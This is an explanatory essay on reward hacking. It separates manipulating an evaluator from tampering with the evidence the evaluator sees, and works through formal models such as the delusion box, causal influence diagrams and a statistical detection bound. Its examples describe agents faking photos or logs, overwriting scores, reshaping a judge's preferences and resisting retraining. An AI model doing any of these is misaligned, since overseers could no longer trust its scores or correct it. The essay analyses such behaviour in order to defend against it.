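# Distinguishing manipulation of an evaluator from tampering with the evaluator's inputs

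## How a judged task works and where the score can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to complete a task, such as repairing software, booking a flight or mopping a floor. When it has finished, someone has to judge how well it did, usually by giving it a score. Developers use scores to compare agents, to choose which one to release and to train the next version. However, an agent can sometimes earn a high score without doing good work.

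The judge, or evaluator, is whatever turns evidence about the agent's work into a score: a person, a model of a person or an ordinary program. The evidence, or input, is everything that reaches the judge about the outcome, including logs, camera images, test results and the agent's own account. An agent can raise its score by interfering with either one. *Evaluator manipulation* means changing the judge's preferences or leading its reasoning astray to raise the score. *Input tampering* means raising the score by changing the relation between what happened and what the evidence shows. Neither requires a plan. An agent that stumbles on a trick during training and repeats it because the score went up has still manipulated its judge or tampered with its evidence.

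### From the kitchen floor to the score

For example, a robot might clean an office kitchen at night with nobody watching. When it stops, it photographs the floor and sends the pictures, with a short note, to the office manager. In the morning she gives a mark from 1 to 5, and a spreadsheet stores it. The chain has four steps: what happened (the state of the floor), the evidence (the photographs and note), the judge (the manager) and the recorded score. Each step after the first depends on what happened only through the step before it, since the manager never sees the floor and the spreadsheet holds no photographs.

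*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and might therefore close its eyes. The paper's explanation is that real tasks involve getting the outside world into some state, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception.

Grading robots from images is now common practice. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for scoring a robot's behaviour against a task description, typically from camera images. Judges built from language models are also usually limited to the evidence they are given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the context supplied with it and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. A file on disk or a live web page that appears in neither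 $x$ nor $C$ cannot affect the verdict. The survey contrasts these judges with "agentic" ones, which open the files or rerun the code before they decide. This gives them more evidence without making them better at interpreting what they already had, just as the office manager gets more evidence by walking down to the kitchen than she had from photographs.

Scores matter most in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more of it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the goal is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises $V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t r_t]$. This is the expected total of the rewards $r_t$ at each step, with a factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The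 *reward function* is the rule that assigns the rewards. For many tasks nobody can write a good rule by hand, so developers fit a *reward model*, a program that learns from examples how to assign rewards.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of a judged task. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The program looked for the reward function that best explained these choices, and the agent trained on that function. The person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the learned function scored almost all of the agent's practice in the person's place.

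### Four ways to an undeserved mark

Suppose the floor is dirty but the spreadsheet shows a 5. The robot could have got that score in several ways. If the judge itself passed the failed work, the error is a *false positive*.

The agent could have changed what the manager wants. For months its notes have emphasized gleaming taps and clear worktops, and she has come to care about those and stopped minding the floor. The photographs clearly show the crumbs, but she sincerely gives the work a 5. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this route in models where a person's state of mind can change and the agent can influence the change. In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Initially, Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist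 who rates each further exposure at +100. If Bob's preferences at each step determine the score for that step, the best policy over any run longer than two steps is to expose him every time.

The robot could also have steered her reasoning with wording. Her standards are unchanged, but the robot's note under the pictures describes a thoroughly professional finish, and she skims the pictures with that phrase in mind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions of an agent that looks for software defects, and an AI judge scored the agent's explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser's new instructions had the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases full of them. The score rose, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

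Or the robot could have falsified the photographs by sending last Tuesday's picture of a clean floor. The manager would then be applying sound standards and reasoning to a false picture. A physical version of this occurred in OpenAI's 2017 work, when a robot learning to grasp objects placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers kept the human judges and added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

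*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats both a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, who formalize the distinction with causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), point out that what a camera shows changes whenever the agent turns its head. They count a change as tampering only when the agent pushes the relation between the task and the observation beyond its intended range.

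Finally, the robot could have altered the score after the verdict, using its access to the spreadsheet to change the manager's 2 to a 5. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the reward function, because their category covers the scoring program's output as well as its code. The problem here is protecting the record, and it can be set aside because the manager's verdict and the evidence were both correct.

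Changed preferences and steering by wording are both evaluator manipulation, and the false photograph is input tampering. All three are forms of *reward hacking*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Some reward hacking affects neither the judge nor the evidence, such as when a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans makes new messes.

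### A judge that is simply wrong

A false positive can occur without any misconduct. The manager may mistake a film of grease for polish. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models that read both images and text as judges of real robot videos, on a progress scale from 1 to 5, and found none that did well across all tasks. To build their data, they cut some videos of successful attempts short so that they showed only partial progress. A judge that gives such a clip full marks has misjudged genuine footage.

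Genuine footage can also show too little to support any verdict. When Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on recordings of real robots, none signalled that the decisive view was missing. If the kitchen camera has never covered the corner behind the bins, the manager cannot see that corner because of a defect in the set-up. The robot tampers with the input if it leaves part of the floor unswept and turns the camera away from it.

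### Judges the agent has never met

If the robot has had months to influence the manager, one fix is to show the photographs to a judge it has never dealt with. This could be a held-out person, whom the developers keep away from the robot until judging. It could also be a *simulated human judge*, a model that predicts how a person the robot never influenced would score the photographs.

The essay *human in counterfactual loop* describes a procedure for the simulated kind. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. On heads, it consults a person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction. The main attraction in the essay is that this saves human time, which is expensive and slow. Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed similar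 research. The summary of his proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes a system that acts as a human operator would have if one had been involved.

Another reason is protection against influence, which Everitt and colleagues make precise. Their agent pursues the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as standing beside the user and doing nothing else. The robot's actual notes cannot change what the manager would have wanted after months of that policy. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar standard, which scores the AI by the preferences a person would have developed without it. They object that this standard gives up any improvement the AI might have made to those preferences, and that it can still reward some undesirable influence.

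Models of particular people already exist. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model examples of one evaluator's past judgments and asks it to predict that evaluator's next ones. For most evaluators, this worked better than a control that used somebody else's examples, most clearly with four to eight examples. Neither kind of stranger has seen the months of earlier notes, but both can still be influenced by tonight's note, because they receive it with the photographs.

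### Accuracy and robustness

Two properties of a judge are relevant to these failures. *Accuracy* is how often its verdict is right when the evidence is genuine. *Robustness* is how little its verdict changes when the wording or presentation changes but the facts shown stay the same. Robustness alone does not make a judge useful, since a manager who gives every kitchen a 3 is perfectly robust.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) measured the accuracy and robustness of LLM judges separately. Accuracy was agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance. Robustness was how often a verdict stayed the same after a change that should not affect it, such as adding a made-up statement that 90% of people prefer the second answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than LLaDA-2.1-flash on accuracy (0.30 against 0.22) but lower on robustness (0.74 against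 0.85). The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 0.05, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. After this training, the model picked the better answer less often on ordinary chat items (90.5%, down from 93.6%) but more often on items they had altered in ways that preserved the meaning or the ranking (82.6%, up from 78.3%).

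In practice, a judge's accuracy and robustness often improve together. Among the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was reversed, though one strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, still did so in 14.7% of cases. Accuracy can already be high, but robustness lags. The 60 judge designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) averaged 96.5% accuracy on its benchmark. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording a request reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 judges, and the drop was large enough to be practically meaningful on two of them.

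### The two-swap test

To find where an undeserved score came from, one can change a single link in the chain and see whether the error remains. The *two-swap test* does this twice, once by giving the same evidence to another judge and once by giving the original judge genuine evidence. These are the results for the kitchen with a dirty floor and a recorded score of 5:

| What went wrong | Does a new judge remove the error? | Does genuine evidence remove it? |
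|---|---|---|
| Months of notes changed the manager's priorities | Yes | No, the photographs were already genuine |
| A confident note steered her reading | Yes, if the new judge is robust | No, the photographs were already genuine |
| The robot sent an old picture of a clean floor | No | Yes |
| The robot overwrote her mark | No | No |
| She mistook grease for polish | Yes, if the new judge is accurate | No, the photographs were already genuine |

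The test shows whether the fault is in the judge or in the evidence. Finding out whether the agent caused it takes a separate inquiry, because an honest mistake produces the same pattern as manipulation. A note that makes false statements about the floor is harder to classify because it is both persuasion and evidence.

Researchers already run both tests, changing the judge in one and the text it reads in the other. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents trained against a small judge that did not reason before answering earned higher and higher scores from it, while a much larger judge's scores for them fell very low. Changing the judge revealed the error, so the fault lay with the small judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) keeps the agent's actions and surroundings fixed and rewrites only the agent's stated reasoning, so any change in the verdict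 must come from that reasoning.

A replacement judge can share the original's weakness, so an error that persists after the judge swap does not by itself prove tampering. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that tricks found against two judges partly fooled a third from a different model family, while tricks found against a smaller judge hardly fooled it. Proving tampering also requires the evidence swap to remove the error.

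Three common repairs are a simulated human the agent never met, a more accurate judge, and a judge that resists persuasion. The claim under examination is that these address evaluator manipulation but not input tampering. The claim has a limit, because a better judge can catch tampering that leaves traces, such as a photograph with daylight in the window when the robot works at night. But if the false evidence matches in every detail what a clean floor would have produced, the claim is that no judge confined to that evidence can tell whether the floor is clean.

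## Causal models of the two failures

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) is an early formal treatment of falsified evidence. It starts from a standard mathematical model in which an agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations back, and adds a *delusion box* between the two. The box is a function that turns each observation leaving the environment into the observation that reaches the agent. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it, because every action includes both an ordinary action on the environment and a program for the box.

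A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can set the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau derive when it will do so. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $p$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if every world without a box gives full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently sure that the box exists.

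Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. A goal-seeking agent has a goal that its designers defined in terms of its observations, and it gets more credit for reaching the goal sooner. If honest work takes ten steps and a faked run of observations takes three, this agent uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is below 1%. A prediction-seeking agent gets credit for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which gets credit for learning about its surroundings, has no lasting use for the box.

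### Early replies to the delusion box

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that agents built to maximise reward will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed instead an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. The agent can learn this function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Dewey's *observation-utility* agent applies its own function to what it observes instead of relying on a reward signal, so it gains nothing by seizing the signal.

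That protects the scoring rule but not necessarily the observations. If the function depends only on observations, the agent still benefits from faking them, as the goal-seeking agent above does. People are also vulnerable to tampering. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent whose job is to learn and satisfy human wishes could have a motive to distribute the drug, because that would make its job easier.

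Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, addressed the delusion box by changing the utility function's input. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and the utility function scores the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he judges from his mental picture of the kitchen that they are happy, and he would avoid anything that made the picture less accurate.

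His first example has an environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees with values of its own choosing. In the agent's model, the score depends on the hidden variable, so overwriting gains nothing. The variables follow a fixed pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so an agent that blinds itself by overwriting also gradually loses track of the answer. In the second example, an agent that keeps watching averages 0.875 per step, against 0.5 for one that blinds itself.

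Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. The designers must also describe their target in advance, such as "John Smith is healthy", and hope that the description matches something in the model the agent later learns. That model must also be accurate. A short companion note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and argues that agents with bad models would fail in such simple ways long before self-delusion became an issue.

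Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add that it is hard to write a utility function over an agent's internal states when those states are opaque, as they are in a neural network. "Wireheading" usually means an agent seizing control of its own reward. They tried to keep the convenience of rewards by having the agent treat each reward as evidence about the true utility function. They show that this change alone makes no difference, because the agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

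Their solution lets the agent take only actions for which two predictions agree: the reward it will receive in the resulting state, and the reward that its beliefs about the true utility function would lead it to expect there. The predictions differ when a sensor is rigged, because the agent is certain of receiving a reward of 1 but has no matching reason to think the state is good. Under this restriction, the agent's objective depends only on the state of the world and not on the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build the two sets of beliefs so that they agree whenever nobody has tampered. In their model the judge also sees the true state, and the corruption happens after the verdict, as when the robot overwrites the manager's mark.

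### How to read a causal influence diagram

These proposals protect different steps between the agent's work and its score. To compare them, Everitt and colleagues redrew several as *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

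The diagrams help to find *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, which is a chain of arrows that all point forwards. In the kitchen, the robot's cleaning affects the floor, the floor affects the photographs and the photographs affect the mark, so all three lie on such a path. The weather outside is not on such a path, because the robot cannot change it.

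If every path from a variable to the rewards passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it.

A missing path in the diagram proves that an incentive is absent, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The manager, for instance, could receive a photograph and ignore it. Showing that an incentive exists requires adding numbers to the diagram or finding an example.

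### Where tampering enters

Everitt and colleagues write $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the agent's action. A reward function with settings $\Theta$ gives the state $S_t$ a score of $R(S_t; \Theta)$. The observed reward, which the agent receives, is $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, where $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the settings in use at time $t$. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, where $\Theta^R_*$ stands for the settings that would reward the intended task.

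In this model the reward function reads the true state, so only its settings can go wrong. To study false evidence, the paper adds an observation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$ and has the reward function read observations instead. $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the evidence relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. For the kitchen robot, it covers everything that determines which photograph the manager receives for a given floor. An agent can then raise its reward along three kinds of path:

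- **Doing the work:** $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, or $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ if the judge sees only observations.
- **Reward-function tampering:** $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$.
- **Input tampering:** $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

The phrase "features that matter for the task" is essential to the definition. If the robot holds a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens, the camera still accurately records what is in front of it. The relation between the camera's photograph and the dirt has changed, even though the photograph's relation to the whole state of the kitchen has not.

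Reward-function tampering includes changing a person's preferences, changing the scoring program, and corrupting the feedback that trains the program. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. The robot's flattering note is harder to classify. It could briefly change how the manager judges, which would be a change in $\Theta^R$, or it could exploit an existing weakness in how she reads, which the paper would call gaming a badly specified reward function.

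Developers already use the path criterion to analyse training methods. *MONA* (2025) presents a method that gives an action no credit for rewards at later steps and relies on an overseer's approval to bring in longer-term considerations. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent trained with MONA can have one only for the state and rewards of the current step. This removes schemes that need several steps to increase reward, but tampering that increases reward immediately is still on a path, whether it changes the reward function or the evidence.

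### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both problems with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The intended task is to bring only diamonds to a goal area.

In the version with a modifiable reward function, the observed reward is $\Theta^R_{\text{diamond}}$ times the number of diamonds in the goal area plus $\Theta^R_{\text{rock}}$ times the number of rocks there. Each $\Theta^R$ setting has its own tile on the grid, and the agent switches the setting between −1 and +1 by standing on that tile. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers intend the agent to visit the user and stay off the setting tiles. A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, switches both settings to +1 and collects both rocks and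 diamonds.

In the version with modifiable evidence, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only the four tiles to the upper right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and the paper compares them to pictures taped to the camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

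Applying these rules to a few possible outcomes gives the following rewards for a single time step:

| Outcome | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user has corrected the settings; one diamond in the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| The agent has avoided the user; one rock in the goal area | 1 | −1 |
| The agent has switched both settings to +1; one diamond and one rock in the goal area | 2 | 0 |
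| Nothing on the lens; one real diamond in the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Four fake diamonds on the lens; no real diamond in the goal area | Up to 4 | 0 |

The fake diamonds can bring less than 4 because some of the view may fall outside the goal area.

The two-swap test gives opposite results for the two tampered grids. When the agent has switched both settings to +1, putting the intended reward function back lowers the score from 2 to 0. When the agent has filled its view with fake diamonds, the reward function already counts diamonds as intended, so replacing it with another function that counts the diamonds in view leaves the score unchanged, while clearing the lens lowers it to 0.

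### A reward function the agent could not have influenced

The paper describes several ways to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function. One is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. If the agent takes into account that its future self will follow a changed reward function, it has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function would guide all its future actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the setting tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Another way is for the agent to treat the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. That agent goes straight to the user to find out what the task is, but its designers must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants.

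The *counterfactual reward function* comes closest to the simulated human judge. Everitt and colleagues write $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ for the fixed, harmless policy and $\tilde\Theta^R_t$ for the reward function that would have resulted from it. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts which states the plan would lead to and works out what the reward function would have become under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. It then scores the predicted states with that function:

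$$\sum_i R(S_i; \tilde\Theta^R_i)$$

In the grid, an agent following $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ goes to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward function to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Switching the real setting tiles cannot raise a plan's score, because the agent's plans are scored by the reward function that would have resulted from $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, under which it never touches the tiles.

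This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world will change, and scores only the state of the world, not its own settings. The first assumption can fail if other people can see the reward function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Even when the assumptions hold, the agent still has a reason to learn more about what the user would have wanted. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could even forcefully interrogate the user to find out. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. It can estimate the counterfactual function only if the user's feedback works the same way in both courses of events.

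### What happens when that judge sees only evidence

In the formula above, the counterfactual reward function takes the true state of the world, $S_i$, as input, so it doesn't need observations of that state. Everitt and colleagues prove their result for this case and treat input tampering separately. The rest of the argument is derived from their definitions and is not one of their numbered claims.

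Suppose the uninfluenced judge receives only observations. The reward at the second step is then $R_2 = R(O_2; \tilde\Theta^R_2)$, where $O_2 = O(S_2; \Theta^O_2)$. The agent's first action can still change the real reward function, $\Theta^R_2$, but the reward now depends on $\tilde\Theta^R_2$, which comes from the safe policy. This removes the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ remains because it doesn't pass through the reward function.

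A remaining path shows only that an incentive is possible, but the agent in the grid with fake diamonds actually has one. Suppose the counterfactual reward function is the one already in use, which counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent has not influenced this function, and the function's intended goal is correct. The agent still earns more by filling the view with fake diamonds than by bringing a real one to the goal. Using an uninfluenced reward function therefore removes the incentive to tamper with the function, but not with its inputs.

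*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a more general result about an agent that can alter its own observations directly. Suppose one action always produces an observation worth the maximum reward of 1, whatever the true state, while honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1. The best policy then always takes the tampering action, because taking an honest action once and then returning to the best policy loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. The proof depends on the judge only through the reward it gives each observation, so replacing the judge makes no difference unless the new one gives the faked observation a lower reward.

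A judge who knows that the grid with fake diamonds contains only one real diamond should reject a view that shows four. The agent could respond by taping a single fake diamond where a real one would appear in the goal area. If that view exactly matches an honest one, the judge cannot tell them apart, a limit that the next section examines. The agent would then earn 1 per step, the same as for honest work, so it would gain from faking only if faking were quicker or easier.

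*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds this difference in effort into a cleaning task. A five-by-five room contains four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not register as dirty, including covered patches, while the true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. Covering all four patches therefore gives the maximum sensor count without any trips to the bin. The sensor reading would be the same for any judge, including one who had no contact with the agent.

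The counterfactual method does not work for the camera. If the agent were scored on what the camera would have shown had it followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ throughout, its real work would not appear in the picture, and it would have no reason to do any. The judge would need to know what an untouched camera would have shown of the floor as it really is now. Producing that picture requires knowing the state of the floor, which is what the photograph was supposed to establish. Everitt and colleagues identify the underlying difficulty when they compare the two functions. Anyone can feed a reward function an input and see the score, but the function that produces the evidence takes the state of the world as its input, which makes it much harder to query.

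### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on every action and observation so far, so that it can depend on which actions produced the latest view. In the grid with fake diamonds, the correct solution is to take one step up, move right and stop. A *history-based reward* could be given only for that sequence. An agent that visited the tile for fake diamonds would get no reward, however many diamonds appeared in its view.

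Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) reliably completes the task. They say this solution may be impractical. If the designers already know a sequence of actions that works, it is usually easier to program the agent to carry it out. In practice, designers need a reward function that detects success and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of achieving it. Such a function is hard to design when the agent can influence the evidence of success. In an unpredictable or unknown environment, a reliable policy may itself need observations that are informative about the task.

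The remedy also assumes that the recorded actions are genuine. This holds in the formal model, where the reward function receives them directly. But if the kitchen robot writes its own activity log, it can falsify the log as well as the photographs. A history-based reward also cannot by itself stop reward-function tampering, since the original function cannot penalise the agent once a different function has taken its place. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with one of the methods that protect the reward function.

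### Rewarding what the agent believes

The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal. An agent that plans ahead usually has a predictive model, which forecasts what the agent will observe after different actions. The model summarises the past in a *belief state*, such as a set of probabilities for where the diamonds are. A *belief-based reward* scores the belief state instead of the latest observation. Observations still matter because they keep the beliefs tied to reality.

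In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view, and it can clear the lens again after taping fake pictures to it. Tracking the real diamond's position helps the model predict what the agent will see once the lens is clear. A reward function that reads the diamond's position from the belief state gives no reward for the fake pictures.

Everitt and colleagues attach two main conditions to this. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function mistakes for success. The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. A model that learns to predict observations need not represent the crumbs behind the bins if no possible future observation would reveal them. A belief state cannot hold more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. Beliefs are useful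 because they condense a long history into the information the agent uses to plan. Finding out what a trained model knows is a separate problem, which is the subject of the thought experiment about a vault.

The predictive model can also change during training. One version might encode 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite outcome. An agent that anticipates such changes may try to preserve its old model, which could mean resisting further training. An agent that plans as though its current model will stay in use has no such incentive, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

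Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with a protected reward function in a single diagram. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with either the reward function or its input. They say the theory still needs practical algorithms and experiments, and it leaves open how to write a good reward function. They prefer removing the incentive to tamper over isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences.

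### When the agent uses the same evidence

For simplicity, the paper's model of input tampering gives the agent and the reward function the same observations. This weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate observations to choose its later actions. For example, an agent that covers its only camera with fake diamonds has more trouble finding its way around the grid. The diagram shows this dependence as a path from the current observation through the agent's next action to a later reward.

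The protection is only partial. Ring and Orseau point out that their reinforcement-learning agent can replace the reward in each observation and leave the rest unchanged, so it keeps receiving information about the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

If the judge's observations are separate from the agent's, the agent can falsify the judge's without obscuring its own view. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the net incentive to tamper. The kitchen robot, for example, steers by its live camera but sends the manager saved pictures. It can replace tonight's pictures with last Tuesday's and still see where it is going.

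## What no judge can recover from altered evidence

If an agent tapes a fake diamond exactly where a real one would appear, the judge sees the same thing it would see if the real diamond were there. Even a better judge cannot then tell the fake from the real diamond, whether the judge is a person, a simulated person or a program.

Suppose that a piece of work either succeeds or fails, and that the judge receives evidence $e$ about it, such as a log. Let $P_1(e)$ be the probability of the judge receiving $e$ after a success, and $P_0(e)$ the probability after a failure. A judge is any rule $\psi$ that gives each possible $e$ a probability $\psi(e)$ of passing. A decisive judge uses only 0 and 1, while one who tosses a coin over doubtful cases also uses values in between. The judge passes these shares of the successes and the failures:

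$$\text{successes: } \sum_e P_1(e)\,\psi(e) \qquad\qquad \text{failures: } \sum_e P_0(e)\,\psi(e)$$

If the agent falsifies the evidence of its failures so that it has the same distribution as the evidence of its successes, then $P_0 = P_1$ and the two sums are equal. The judge therefore passes failures exactly as often as successes.

This holds for every $\psi$, so a simulated human judge, a more accurate judge and a judge that ignores flattery all give successes and failures the same pass rate. The same is true of a panel of experts or a judge who thinks for a week, as long as they work only from $e$. If the judge gives marks from 1 to 5, the same argument shows that each mark is as likely after a success as after a failure.

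The proof applies only if $e$ includes everything the judge receives and any coin she tosses is unrelated to the outcome. If the office manager also hears from a night porter who walked through the kitchen, the porter's report is part of $e$. The result is that the judge cannot pass the successes while rejecting the failures. She does not have to pass the falsified work, since she could reject everything.

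### When the evidence differs a little

Most falsified evidence differs somewhat from the genuine kind. The *total variation distance* $d$ measures the difference. Take any set of possible evidence, such as all logs that contain the word "pass", and compare how often successes and failures produce evidence in that set. The distance $d$ is the largest gap that any set gives:

$$d = \max_R \, |P_1(R) - P_0(R)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_e |P_1(e) - P_0(e)|$$

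It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates: the share of successes that the judge passes and the share of failures that she rejects. Someone who passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however common success is. If a judge passes the work whenever the evidence falls in some set $R$, her balanced accuracy is

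$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_1(R) + 1 - P_0(R)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_1(R) - P_0(R)\big] \le \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

The best possible judge reaches this limit by passing the work whenever the evidence is at least as likely after a success as after a failure. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove this in their version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, where a test's two error rates always add up to at least $1-d$. The version in *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) also covers randomised tests, so a judge cannot beat the limit by deciding partly at random.

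A judge can sometimes detect a faint trace by collecting many pieces of evidence, because $d$ can grow as independent observations accumulate, but the growth may be too slow to matter. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of $n$ readings from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on either 0 or $1/n$. An inequality in the notes limits $d$ to $1/\sqrt{2n}$, so with 100 readings no judge's balanced accuracy can exceed 0.54. If the two distributions are identical, $d$ stays at 0 however many readings the judge collects.

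### A worked example with test logs

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 software repairs and succeeds in 700. After each attempt, the judge receives a log that may show "pass". When the logs are unaltered, "pass" appears for 95% of successes (665 attempts) and 10% of failures (30 attempts). An attempt with a "pass" log therefore has a 665/695, or 95.7%, chance of having succeeded. The distance $d$ is 0.85, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.925.

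Now suppose the agent starts to falsify the logs of its failures. The success rate stays at 70%, and only the share of failures with a "pass" log changes:

| Failures that show "pass" | Chance that a "pass" run succeeded | Distance $d$ | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest logs) | 95.7% | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| 95% | 70.0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 68.9% | 0.05 | 0.525 |

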